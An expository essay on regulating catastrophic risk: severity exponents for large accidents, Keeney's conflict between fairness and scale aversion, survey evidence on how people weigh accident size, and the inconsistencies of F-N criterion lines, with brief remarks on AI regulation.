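Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures. Road barriers would prevent three single deaths a year. A stronger chemical tank would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 1,000 people, which equals one expected death a year. With a severity exponent of 1.2, the tank scores almost 4 and the barriers 3, so the regulator buys the tank and accepts two more deaths a year on average. With an exponent of 2, the tank scores 1,000, and the regulator would choose it over barriers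 that prevented 999 single deaths a year.

Squaring also gives oddly unequal weights to deaths within a single accident. The first death adds one point to the harm score, while the thousandth adds 1,999. Reducing the explosion's death toll from 1,000 to 999 would therefore count as much as preventing 1,999 accidents that each kill one person.

This is a strong objection to weighting lives by how many other people die with them. It is weaker against the indirect-harm argument, which values each life equally and adds the accident's other damage. It also does not rule out using scale aversion to break ties between options with the same expected deaths. But a regulator who adopts an exponent above 1 goes further and may accept more expected deaths to avoid large accidents.

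Economists often defend neutrality by pointing to cost-benefit analysis, which usually ignores accident size. Linnerooth-Buyer shows that this neutrality comes from two assumptions, not from the method itself. The first is that people at risk care only about their own chance of survival, and the second is that nobody else would pay to protect them. Both are false, since people also care how they die and their relatives would pay to keep them alive.

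### Families that should fly together

If the analysis counts relatives' grief, harm per death can fall as accidents get larger. In Schelling's example, a family of four chooses among four aircraft, one of which will crash. The expected number of deaths in the family is one however they choose. If they all fly separately, one dies and three people mourn. If they fly two and two, there is a 50% chance that two die and the two survivors each mourn both of them, an average of two losses mourned. If they all fly together, no family member mourns another. Rheinberger and Treich quote Schelling as saying that it is in society's interest for families to be "permitted and encouraged" to fly together.

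The economist Richard Zeckhauser extended the idea in 1976. According to Linnerooth-Buyer, he reasoned that people might be willing to pay less in total to prevent a catastrophe, because whole families and communities would die together and leave less suffering behind.

Grouping deaths reduces grief only if the dead are the people who would have mourned one another. A factory explosion usually kills workers from many households, whose families are at home, so it causes as much grief as the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Schelling's case shows that grouping deaths can reduce indirect harm as well as increase it, so a penalty based only on the number of deaths will sometimes give extra weight to an accident that does less indirect harm than separate deaths would.

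### Keeney's conflict between fairness and scale aversion

A less obvious difficulty is that a regulator who prefers to spread individual risk evenly must accept larger accidents, as Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). If one of two people bears a 20% risk of death and the other bears none, there is a 20% chance of one death and no chance of two. If each instead bears an independent 10% risk, there is an 18% chance of exactly one death and a 1% chance of two. Expected deaths are 0.2 in both cases.

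The general result takes only a few lines. Let p and q be the two people's risks, and let h(1) and h(2) be the harm scores for one death and for two, with a score of zero if nobody dies. Both people die with probability pq, and exactly one dies with probability p + q − 2pq. Expected harm is therefore

(p + q) × h(1) + pq × (h(2) − 2 × h(1))

Evening out the two risks leaves p + q unchanged and raises pq. A regulator who always prefers more equal risks must therefore give two deaths in one accident a lower harm score than two separate deaths, which makes the last bracket negative. If the harm score is N^b, the severity exponent b must be below 1. The same reasoning applies to larger groups, because we can shift risk between two people at a time.

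Linnerooth-Buyer illustrates the conflict with a group of 1,000 people. If two of them each face a 50% chance of death and the rest face none, at most two can die. If all 1,000 share the risk equally, at 1 in 1,000 each, everyone could die, though this is very unlikely. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but most people would call the equal split fairer.

The formula pq gives the chance of a double death only if the two risks are independent. If a lottery exposes one of the two people to the hazard and never both, the risk can be shared equally, at 10% each, with no chance that both die. If each person still carries a 10% risk but one failure kills either both or neither, the chance of a double death is 10% instead of 1%. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) argues that Keeney's assumption of independence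 limits the relevance of his result to real catastrophes, and extends the result to dependent risks. According to Rheinberger and Treich's summary of the extension, fairness still conflicts with avoiding catastrophe whenever shifting risk to the less exposed person does not reduce the correlation between the two people's risks. For AI, this correlation could be high if the organizations share a model.

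Linnerooth-Buyer's more basic objection is to Keeney's use of expected utility theory, under which a regulator can consider only the probabilities of different death tolls, not how the risk arises. She doubts that the theory is the right standard of rationality, since many people keep violating it even after being told they are doing so.

A simpler solution is to measure fairness separately, because fairness concerns who bears the risk and a score based only on the number of deaths leaves that out. A regulator can then decide how much fairness to trade for smaller accidents. Keeney himself moved in this direction in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985), which distinguished the fairness of the process that puts people at risk from the fairness of the resulting deaths. Fairness and scale aversion can still favor opposite choices, but a regulator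 can value both without contradicting herself.

### Diamond's two people and a coin

An example that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967 separates these values more cleanly. Two people's lives depend on a fair coin, and exactly one death is expected in each of three situations:

- **Shared fate:** both live if the coin lands heads, and both die if it lands tails.
- **Lot:** the coin decides which one dies.
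- **Named victim:** the second person dies however the coin lands.

Shared fate is the most catastrophic of the three. Exactly one person dies in both the lot and the named-victim case, so the two have the same distribution of deaths, but the lot gives each person an equal chance of dying.

Rheinberger and Treich use the example to test several social welfare functions, which are formulas for scoring how well a society is doing. The utilitarian formula adds up everyone's well-being. Prioritarian formulas give extra weight to people who are worse off, judged either by their prospects before the coin lands (*ex ante*) or by their fates afterward (*ex post*). Transformed formulas calculate the average well-being for each result of the coin and then apply another function to that average. The table values a life at 1 and a death at 0, and uses square roots and squares as example functions. Higher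 scores are better.

| Welfare function | Calculation | Shared fate | Lot | Named victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Add each person's expected well-being | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Take the square root of each person's expected well-being, then add | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | For each result, add the square roots of actual well-being; then average the results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
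| Transformed, square root | For each result, take the square root of average well-being; then average the results | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Transformed, square | For each result, square average well-being; then average the results | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the transformed functions give different values to shared fate and the lot. A planner who uses the square root is scale averse, and one who uses the square is scale accepting. In 2010, the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a scale-accepting function out of concern for equality of outcomes, since neither person is worse off than the other if both die. Rheinberger and Treich note with some surprise that many economic models of climate policy use the utilitarian formula, which gives no extra weight to catastrophes.

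A scale-averse planner who uses the square-root function gives up three other principles. The most visible is fairness of chances. Most people would think it better to draw lots than to pick the victim in advance, but this planner gives both options the same score and so has no reason to prefer the lottery.

The planner also violates the Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option that everyone prefers. Suppose shared fate becomes safer, so that the chance of both people dying falls to 40%. Each person now has a 60% chance of survival, compared with 50% under the lot, so both prefer shared fate. The planner still imposes the lot, because it scores 0.71 and shared fate scores 0.6. This raises expected deaths from 0.8 to 1. A defender could answer that each person thinks only of their own survival, while the planner wants someone to be left to carry on. This may be reasonable for a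 president and vice president, but the reason is then again an indirect harm, the loss of a government.

The remaining loss is separability, the principle that people whom a decision does not affect should make no difference to it. Suppose only one person faces the coin flip, and a doctor could replace it with certain survival in poor health, worth 0.3. If a second person, whom the treatment cannot affect, is sure to live, the coin flip scores 0.85 and the treatment 0.81, so the planner refuses the treatment. If the second person is sure to die, the coin flip scores 0.35 and the treatment 0.39, so the planner orders the treatment, even though the patient's situation is the same.

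Someone might accept all three drawbacks, but a scale-averse planner still wouldn't necessarily spend more on safety whenever a risk becomes more catastrophic. Rheinberger and Treich show in a simple model that this planner spends more on reducing losses than a utilitarian would. Whether spending rises further as the risk becomes more spread out depends on finer details of the function.

### Accidents as signals

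All of these formulas depend on how many people die. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff rejected that approach in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), arguing that an accident's effect on society depends heavily on what it signals about future risk. A train crash can kill many people but have little effect beyond the victims' families, because people already know roughly how safe trains are. A much smaller accident with an unfamiliar technology can change how safe people think every similar installation is.

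Their example was Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Nobody died in the accident, but it led to stricter regulation, stronger opposition to nuclear power and heavy costs for the whole industry. Its harm score under N^b is zero, whatever the severity exponent. An accident can also be a signal to people in other countries. Rheinberger and Treich cite a survey of people living near a nuclear plant in China, who thought an accident there was much more likely, and much less acceptable, after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

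It is less clear how much of the reaction a regulator should count as harm. If people learned from Three Mile Island that reactors were more dangerous than they had thought, the danger existed before the accident, and stricter rules brought benefits as well as costs. If people overreacted, the costs were real but came from a mistake, and a regulator might do better to correct the mistake than to plan around it. Sunstein has complained that rich countries overspend on unlikely disasters because the public overestimates the risk of dreaded events. Rheinberger and Treich see no contradiction between this complaint and his worry about the 200 million deaths, because people can overestimate the risk of rare events such as plane crashes and ignore even rarer ones altogether.

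Signals are therefore a reason to stop using the number of deaths as a stand-in for everything else an accident causes, not a reason for a neutral line or a steep one. Slovic and his colleagues recommended tracing the likely consequences of each kind of accident instead.

### Counting indirect harm once

Keeney had proposed something similar in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980). He split the consequences of deaths into a direct personal impact and an indirect impact on society, modeled each separately, and combined the two models. If the severity exponent only stands in for indirect harm, analysts who model that harm well don't need the exponent.

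Keeping the extra weight after counting indirect harm separately would count the same harm twice. Suppose analysts study a possible explosion with 1,000 deaths and estimate that its indirect harm is as bad as another 500, for a total of 1,500. If they also apply an exponent of 1.2 to the deaths, those deaths count as 3,981 and the total rises to 4,481. The exponent adds 2,981, about six times the estimated indirect harm. Rheinberger and Treich mention a proposal that could lead to this overlap. It would put weighted deaths into cost-benefit analysis at the usual money value per death. An analyst who follows it and also lists lost production or cleanup costs may count those costs twice.

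Using a larger exponent to allow for crowded hospitals can also count some deaths twice. If an explosion fills the hospitals and some burn patients die for lack of a bed, N already includes their deaths.

There could still be two reasons to use an exponent after analysts have tried to count all the indirect harm. The first is a belief that deaths are worse in themselves when they happen together, though anyone who holds it must accept the drawbacks that Diamond's example reveals. The second is that the analysts may have left out a harm, such as a loss of trust in government, because nobody knew how to measure it. A rough allowance for that harm then makes sense, but it should vary with the technology as well as the death toll, since Three Mile Island did so much damage without killing anyone.

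This makes it risky to borrow an exponent from one industry for another. An exponent chosen for chemical plants reflects a guess about how much other damage comes with each death in a chemical accident. An AI failure that disabled a country's payment system might kill few people but do enormous harm, and an exponent applied to the number of deaths would miss most of that harm.

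## What people choose when asked to trade accident size against frequency

TU Delft attributes the steep slope of limits like the Dutch one to the public's dislike of large death tolls. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tested this idea by asking people to imagine setting safety policy and choosing between accidents of different sizes. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from 16 works from 1981 to 2012. Three results point to scale aversion, 13 point to scale acceptance, and three are mixed.

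The tally makes it hard to claim that the public wants steep limits, but it is a poor guide to what people do want because the studies asked different questions. Some compared one large accident with many small ones, others compared a certain loss with a gamble, and others asked who should receive a scarce medicine. A few of the 13 look more like indifference to accident size, or a wish to treat people fairly, than a preference for large accidents.

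### One large accident or many small ones

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, a 1984 paper by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, argued that accidents matter as signals. In one of the several experiments it drew on, they asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents. Rheinberger and Treich note that reducing the frequency of the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%, but they do not give the figure for the single-death accidents. If it was higher, some students may simply have picked the option that saved more lives, as a scale-neutral person would.

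Research for London's Underground railway avoided this problem. After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, the operator paid for a long research program on how much to spend on safety. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) recounts the results. About half of all Underground deaths could be expected to come from accidents that kill ten or more people, so placing extra value on preventing those accidents would have changed the budget considerably.

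*Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) draws on 30 discussion groups held in 1994 with people who used both the Underground and cars. Participants were given the statement that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate ones. Of the 222 who answered, 20% agreed, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that the 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but some of them may have disagreed because they thought the two cases were equally bad.

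Participants then chose between two schemes that cost the same and would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one in large accidents and the other in small ones. The small-accident scheme was preferred by 46% and the large-accident scheme by 23%, while 31% thought the two equally good. So there was no majority for giving extra weight to either large or small accidents.

The researchers then asked how many small accidents one scheme would have to prevent to be as good as the other. On a simple average of the answers, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later decided this average was misleading. If half of a group values large-accident deaths at twice the small-accident value and the other half does the opposite, the group is evenly split, but the average ratio is 1.25 in favor of whichever kind of death is in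 the numerator. A corrected method gave a ratio of 0.79.

These findings mattered because British Rail had already adopted a premium for large accidents. From 1994 it valued preventing a death at £715,330 if the passenger or worker had substantial control over the risk, as on a station platform. It used £2 million if the risk affected many people with little or no control over it, or was already high. The higher figure came from the judgment of experienced decision-makers, not from passengers.

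Two further surveys undermined that premium. In 1998, only 20% of 130 people thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterward, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage. The share rose only to 23% when researchers repeated the survey with 150 people from the London commuter area. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) concluded that feelings about different hazards affected people's priorities, but much less than the values in public policy implied. In 2003 the rail industry dropped the premium and adopted the government's road safety figure for every rail accident.

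The industry checked its decision in 2006 with two much larger surveys, one of 1,033 people interviewed at home and one of 1,957 people online. Respondents valued preventing a death in a large train collision at 1.18 times a death in a single-fatality accident, and a death in a tunnel fire at 1.11 times. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) found no significant premium for accidents with several deaths. Even if the 1.18 ratio is real, it is far smaller than the Dutch line implies. For an accident that kills ten people, a ratio of 1.18 corresponds to a severity exponent of about 1.07, while the Dutch line's exponent of 2 would require a ratio of 10.

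Officials may weigh accident size against frequency differently from the public. Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, gave Swedish administrators and members of the public the same choices. Members of the public most often chose to avoid many small accidents instead of one large one. Rheinberger and Treich report that roughly 40% of the administrators favored each option and 20% had no preference. The two groups otherwise gave very similar answers.

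*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) also tested lay people and hazard experts, using accidents with 1 to 100 deaths, and found no aversion to large accidents in either group. In one task, people chose between road safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people they killed. Rheinberger estimated a severity exponent of 0.84 from these choices, which makes an accident with six deaths about as bad as 4.5 separate deaths. The same exponent would make an accident with 1,000 deaths about as bad as 330 separate deaths, but that figure is unreliable because the experiment covered only one to six deaths a year.

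In his other task, participants stated the death toll that would make two gambles equally bad, and each answer became the starting point for the next question. This produced a series of death tolls separated by equal steps in that person's harm score. If the series runs 10, 20, 35, 57, each step adds more deaths than the one before, so the exponent is below 1. Most participants had exponents below 1, as did most of those in a 2006 study by Abrahamsson and Johansson that used the same method for up to 1,000 deaths.

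### Three results in favor of scale aversion

The earliest contrary result came from Max Hammerton and colleagues in a 1982 technical note with the same title as Keeney's paper, *Equity and Public Risk*. They asked 118 people to choose between two outcomes for a group of 100 people. In one, a person not yet identified would certainly die, and in the other, each person would bear an independent 1% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. One hundred respondents chose the certain death, which Hammerton and his colleagues took as a sign that most people care more about avoiding catastrophe than about spreading risk equally.

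"Catastrophe" is a strong word for what the respondents were avoiding, since the independent risks carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of more than five. The result also failed to replicate. *Equity in Social Risk* (Keller and Sarin, 1988) studied choices of this kind, and according to Rheinberger and Treich, 42 of 53 people preferred to let everyone take the risk. Support for the certain death was therefore 21%, down from 85% in the first experiment. People's attitudes to accident size are not firm if they reverse this easily, so the first experiment is weak evidence for scale aversion and the second is weak evidence against it.

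Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991), in *Elicitation of Decision-Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, surveyed 23 decision-makers in and around Lyon, France (Rheinberger and Treich count 22). The sample was tiny, but it included most of the people who made such decisions there. Respondents considered a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with ten deaths and stated how likely an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would have to be to seem equally bad. A scale-neutral person would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Someone with an exponent of 2 would answer 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The respondents were strongly scale averse.

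These officials were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger and Treich caution that they may have had other constraints in mind. A mayor may lose office over a disaster but rarely over scattered deaths. That would explain the answers even if the officials didn't think deaths are worse when they happen together. It may also explain some steep limits, since officials write them. But the Swedish administrators and Rheinberger's hazard experts did not share the Lyon officials' attitude, so scale aversion isn't simply a result of the job.

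The third result comes from *The Effect of Risk Characteristics on the Willingness to Pay*, in which Itaoka, Saito and colleagues (2006) asked people to choose among ways of reducing deaths from nuclear and fossil-fueled electricity. The nuclear options varied in the probability of a disaster and the number of deaths it would cause, which ranged from 4,000 to 20,000 in Rheinberger and Treich's table. People's choices depended on the number of deaths and not on the probability.

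Rheinberger and Treich classify this as scale aversion, but difficulty with small probabilities, a common problem in such surveys, is at least as natural an explanation. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that in a 1982 British road safety survey of 1,103 people, more than a third of those willing to pay anything offered the same amount for two risk reductions of different sizes. Someone who ignores probability will look scale averse in any experiment that offsets a larger death toll with a lower probability, without having considered the trade and decided that large accidents deserve extra weight.

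### Wording and numbing

Many of the results that point to scale acceptance also have weaknesses. The best-known choice in this literature is the Asian disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 Americans. One program would certainly save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Expected deaths are 400 under both programs, but the death toll varies more under the second, so a scale-averse person should choose the first.

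Most people chose the certain outcome when Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes as lives saved, but not when they described the same outcomes as deaths. James Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001 and added a version that mentioned both lives saved and deaths. The table gives the share of people who chose the certain outcome.

| Wording | Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | Druckman, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
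| Lives saved only | 72% | 68% |
| Lives saved and deaths | – | 43% |
| Deaths only | 22% | 23% |

A person who seems scale averse in the first row would probably seem scale accepting in the last. Baruch Fischhoff thought deaths were the natural way to describe such problems, and in 1983 he found that at least 70% of people chose the gamble for death tolls from 100 to 100,000. His assumption is reasonable for accidents, but the result still depends on describing outcomes as deaths rather than as the equivalent number of lives saved. In the Asian disease problem, the safer program also makes 400 deaths certain. People may gamble because they are unwilling to accept certain deaths, but a regulator choosing between two uncertain accident records never faces that choice.

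Another possible cause is psychophysical numbing, the tendency to feel each additional death less as the total grows. Weber's law describes a similar decline in sensitivity in perception. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested the idea in 1997 using life-saving programs. As the number of people in danger rose, participants became largely insensitive to how many a program would save. Rheinberger and Treich list several suggested reasons, including that people cannot feel the difference between large numbers and that thinking about those they can't save makes helping less satisfying.

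Numbing would produce a severity exponent below 1, like Rheinberger's 0.84. A defender of steep limits could fairly reply that numbing is a failure of imagination that regulators should correct for. But if every death matters equally, that correction raises the exponent only to 1. An exponent of 2 needs another justification, such as indirect harm.

People's answers also depend on the death tolls they have recently seen. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara showed participants differently distributed sets of death tolls before giving them a version of the Asian disease problem, and this changed their choices. They suggest that people judge a death toll against the ones they encounter in daily life. If so, a public that hears mostly about small accidents may react differently from one that has just lived through several disasters, even if nobody's values have changed. Ladbroke Grove is a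 counterexample, since intense coverage of that single crash barely changed opinion.

### Fairness, blame and doubts about prevention

Keller and Sarin's other experiments give reason for caution in interpreting the majority of 13. In one, participants acted as the public health officer for 100 islanders, each with a 15% chance of dying from a disease. There was too little serum to protect everyone fully. If all 100 islanders got a low dose, each would have a 10% risk. If the 50 northerners got all the serum, their risk would fall to 5% while the southerners' stayed at 15%. Both options had ten expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 participants chose the equal doses.

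Equal doses give a slightly wider spread of death tolls, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths against 2.96 for unequal doses, so Rheinberger and Treich count the result as scale accepting. But a difference of 0.04 deaths is unlikely to explain why almost everyone chose equal doses. Participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. They wanted to treat northerners and southerners alike, and Keeney showed that this value conflicts with scale aversion.

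Some people also seem to have answered a different question from the one they were asked. Participants in the Underground study doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, because each has a unique and unpredictable cause. The two schemes were supposed to prevent the same number of deaths, but anyone who doubted this had good reason to choose the small-accident scheme, whatever they thought about accident size. Rheinberger's participants said afterward that a planner should answer for a series of small accidents, whereas a rare large one was more like a random event. Either view could change if people came to believe that large accidents were preventable and that somebody had neglected to prevent them.

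### Dread and open-ended death tolls

Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread explains why people were scale averse about nuclear power and scale accepting about roads. Nuclear accidents are rare and leave people with little control, while driving is familiar and gives them a good deal of control. This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with Itaoka and colleagues' finding, which surprised them, that using the word "nuclear" had no effect on what people would pay.

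Dread also differs from scale aversion. In the 1994 study, people valued preventing a death on the Underground more highly than preventing one on the road. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed the whole difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to large accidents. The corrected averaging method later reduced the Underground premium from 51% to 16%. A regulator who wanted to respect such feelings could set a lower anchor for the dreaded technology without changing the slope.

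The overall pattern is more surprising because, in experiments with money, most people treat a very small chance as if it were larger. This should make rare disasters seem worse and produce scale aversion. Rheinberger and Treich infer that either people don't inflate small chances when lives are at stake or, more likely, other influences outweigh the effect.

Respondents may also doubt the death toll they are given. Someone told that an accident will kill 300 people may suspect that it could kill thousands. If they assume a 90% chance of 300 deaths and a 10% chance of 3,000, the average is 570, so even a person who weighs every death equally should care almost twice as much about preventing the accident as they would if they believed the stated toll.

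Some apparent scale aversion could therefore be disbelief in the stated death toll. A regulator who shares that disbelief should include the larger possible tolls in the risk estimate. A regulator who then also adds an exponent to satisfy public concern counts the same worry twice.

### From trains to AI

All these choices were hypothetical, because researchers cannot let participants decide who dies. People also rarely have to think like a regulator, and the researchers usually told them to ignore what a policy would cost. More recent work, such as *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income* (Abásolo and Tsuchiya, 2019), also used hypothetical scenarios.

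Experiments with real money avoid this problem, but they involve small financial losses rather than deaths. Rheinberger and Treich describe one by Andreas Friedl and colleagues in which people would pay more to insure against a loss that struck them independently than against one that everyone suffered together. This suggests that people mind a loss less when others share it. The result may not apply to accidents that kill many people at once, which can also disrupt hospitals and governments.

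A more serious limit is that most of the experiments involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Only one entry in Rheinberger and Treich's table goes into the millions. It is a ranking task from Sunstein's 2007 work with up to 200 million deaths, and they list its result as scale accepting. That matches Sunstein's fear that people neglect unlikely disasters. But if numbing grows with the death toll, answers about millions of deaths are the least trustworthy. The case for extra weight is also stronger at that size, because a country may not recover, so people's views about 30 deaths on a train do little to settle whether accidents that large deserve it.

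None of the experiments described here were about AI, so using them to predict what people would want from AI regulators is extrapolation, and it isn't clear which experiments to extrapolate from. A serious AI accident, like a nuclear one, would be unfamiliar and hard for ordinary people to control, and the nuclear study is one of the three that Rheinberger and Treich count as showing scale aversion. But many AI failures would happen in hospitals, cars and offices, where the hazard may soon feel as ordinary as traffic.

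A survey could narrow this down by varying the number of deaths and the frequency of AI accidents separately, and by telling some respondents that the death toll has a known maximum and others that it does not. It would also have to check that respondents believe prevention works equally well for large and small accidents. Jones-Lee and Spackman would want the survey done face to face. In an online survey on rail injuries in 2007, 240 of 1,098 people rated an injury that heals within a week without a hospital visit as worse than one that requires a night in hospital and takes up to two weeks to heal.

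## Why criterion lines can give inconsistent verdicts

Surveys could help a regulator choose the slope of a criterion line, but a line of any slope can reject one site and accept another that is far more dangerous. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines can lead to unreasonable or inconsistent conclusions, and recommended minimizing expected disutility instead.

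### Judging a whole curve by one point

To compare a site's F-N curve with a criterion line, a regulator can divide the height of the curve by the height of the line at every number of deaths. Only the largest of these ratios matters for the verdict. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, call it the intolerability measure, *v*. With an anchor of C and a slope of *a*, it is

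v = the largest value of F(N) × N^a / C

The site passes if *v* is at most 1. If *v* is 2, the curve is twice as high as the line at its worst point. A regulator who uses the line to choose between several designs picks the one with the lowest *v*, which is a minimax rule because it minimizes a maximum. The worst point is not necessarily at the largest accident. For the invented fuel depot, under the neutral line with an anchor of 0.1, the worst point was at a single death.

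Suppose the limit is F = 0.01/N. System A has only one kind of accident, which kills 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years. System B can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve follows F = 0.009/N.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerability measure, *v* | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| Verdict | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0125 | 0.067 |
| Expected disutility, severity exponent of 2 | 0.625 | 17.9 |
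| Accidents with 500 or more deaths | None | About 1 in 56,000 a year |

The limit at 50 deaths is 0.0002 a year, and A fails because its frequency is 0.00025, which is 25% too high. B passes because it stays 10% below the limit at every size, although it kills more than five times as many people as A on average.

An aversion to large accidents can't justify this result, because only B can kill more than 50 people at once. If accidents are scored by N^b, B scores worse than A for every severity exponent b of zero or more, so no such score supports the line's verdict on these two systems. With b = 2, B's expected disutility is about 29 times A's.

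Some very large improvements also leave *v* unchanged. Suppose B's operator limits every accident to a single death. Expected deaths fall from 0.067 to 0.009 a year, a cut of 87%. But B still has 0.009 accidents a year with at least one death, so its curve is as close to the line at N = 1 as before and *v* remains 0.9.

Høj's 2023 talk for structural engineers, *F-N Criterion lines*, reworked the argument using curves that just touch the same 0.01/N line. If a site has only one kind of accident and its curve touches the line, expected deaths are 0.01 a year whatever the accident's size, for example one death every 100 years or ten deaths every 1,000 years. If a second site's curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000, its expected deaths are 0.075 a year. Under this criterion, the two sites are equally tolerable, although the second has 7.5 times the expected deaths.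 If its curve continued to 10,000 deaths, the factor would be 9.8.

Jongejan shows why a regulator cannot easily avoid such results by deriving the line from a harm score. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100. If the regulator considers this plant just acceptable and draws the line exactly along its curve, the limit on accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.0101 a year.

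Now suppose the operator makes the 100-death accident impossible. If the regulator squares deaths, each kind of accident contributed 1 to the plant's original expected disutility of 2. The plant could now have 10-death accidents twice as often, 0.02 a year, and be no worse than it was. The line still limits them to 0.0101. That limit would be right only for a regulator who thought 100 deaths were no worse than 10. The proper height of the line at 10 deaths therefore depends on what other accidents the plant can have, which a line fixed in advance can't take into account.

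### Two failures that combine into a pass

Evans and Verlander's other objection, which they considered more serious, was that criterion lines are incoherent, meaning that the verdict can change when a regulator looks at the same risks in a different way. If two systems are both tolerable, both intolerable, or both exactly at the limit, the same should be true of the two combined. Since the combined system does the work of both, its limit should be the sum of their limits.

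Evans and Høj give an example that breaks this rule, using two systems that each have a limit of F = 1/N. One has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people every 100 years. Both are at the limit, with a *v* of 1. The limit for the combined system is 2/N, which allows 0.2 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths and 0.02 with 100 or more. The actual frequencies are 0.11 and 0.01. The combined system's *v* is therefore 0.55, and it passes easily although neither part has become safer.

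If both accidents happen 50% more often, each system has a *v* of 1.5 and fails, but the combined system has a *v* of 0.825 and passes.

A company could take advantage of this. Jongejan reports that Evans and Verlander showed how moving risks between two airlines can change the verdict, and the same numbers illustrate it. Suppose one airline flies only small aircraft that carry 10 people, and the other flies only large aircraft that carry 100. With the higher accident frequencies, both airlines fail. If they swap half their flights, each has half of the small-aircraft crashes and half of the large-aircraft crashes. Each airline then has a *v* of 0.825 and passes, even though the same aircraft make the same flights and crash as often as before.

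This happens because the airlines, assessed separately, exceed the limit at different accident sizes. The small-aircraft airline has too many crashes that kill 10 people but none that kill 100, and the other airline has fewer crashes overall than the limit at 10 deaths permits. Combining them lets one airline's unused allowance offset the other's excess. If two systems have equal limits, their combined *v* is the average of their separate values when both curves are worst at the same size, and lower otherwise. Combining systems errs only toward passing, since two systems that pass separately always pass together if their limits are added.

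If a defender of criterion lines rejected adding the limits and held the combined system to the original limit of 1/N, its *v* would be 1.1, and two tolerable systems would combine into an intolerable one. No single multiplier of the limit works for every pair. A limit of 1.1/N would give the right answer for this pair but the wrong one for two copies of the first system, which together have 0.2 accidents a year with 10 deaths each and so need a limit of 2/N.

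### Dividing a plant to pass the test

Regulators often apply the same criterion line to every plant, whatever its size, so the verdict depends on what they count as one plant.

Suppose a chemical plant has four storage tanks. Each has a 1 in 1 million chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, so the plant's total chance is 1 in 250,000. The Dutch limit for accidents with 20 or more deaths is 1 in 400,000 per year, so the plant fails. If the owner transfers two of the tanks to a new company without moving them, each company has a total of 1 in 500,000 and passes, even though the neighbors are in as much danger as before.

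Stallen and colleagues warned in 1996 that companies could change the verdict this way. According to Jongejan, the Dutch limit on individual risk originally prevented it. If a company split a plant in two, each part counted as the other's neighbor, and the risk to people there would almost certainly have forced one part to close. The Netherlands dropped this safeguard in 2004 when it introduced a new decree on external safety.

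A limit on each plant also does not cap the total national risk. If 100 plants are all at the Dutch limit, the country can expect an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years. With 10,000 such plants, it can expect one every 10 years, even though every plant still meets the limit. A limit on each AI operator would have the same problem.

Choosing too small a unit can make a regulator prefer the more dangerous option. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometer routes for dangerous goods under the Dutch per-kilometer limit. On the first route, every kilometer is exactly at the limit. On the second, one kilometer has five times the permitted risk, and the risk on the other 24 is low. The regulator approves the first route and rejects the second. But an accident with 10 or more deaths is expected once in 400 years on the first route and only about once in 2,000 years on the second, if its other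 24 kilometers add almost nothing.

People who live beside the dangerous kilometer may have good reason to object, because they bear most of the second route's risk. But their objection is about individual risk, and a limit on individual risk can address it directly.

Jongejan suggests starting from a national limit and dividing it among plants or routes. Ideally, a plant or route would get a larger share if reducing its risk cost more. Since those costs are hard to estimate, he proposes setting each share in proportion to the amount of hazardous material there, weighted by how dangerous the material is. A tonne of chlorine, for example, counts as much as eight tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas. In his invented road network, a route that carries 36% of the weighted total gets 36% of the national limit.

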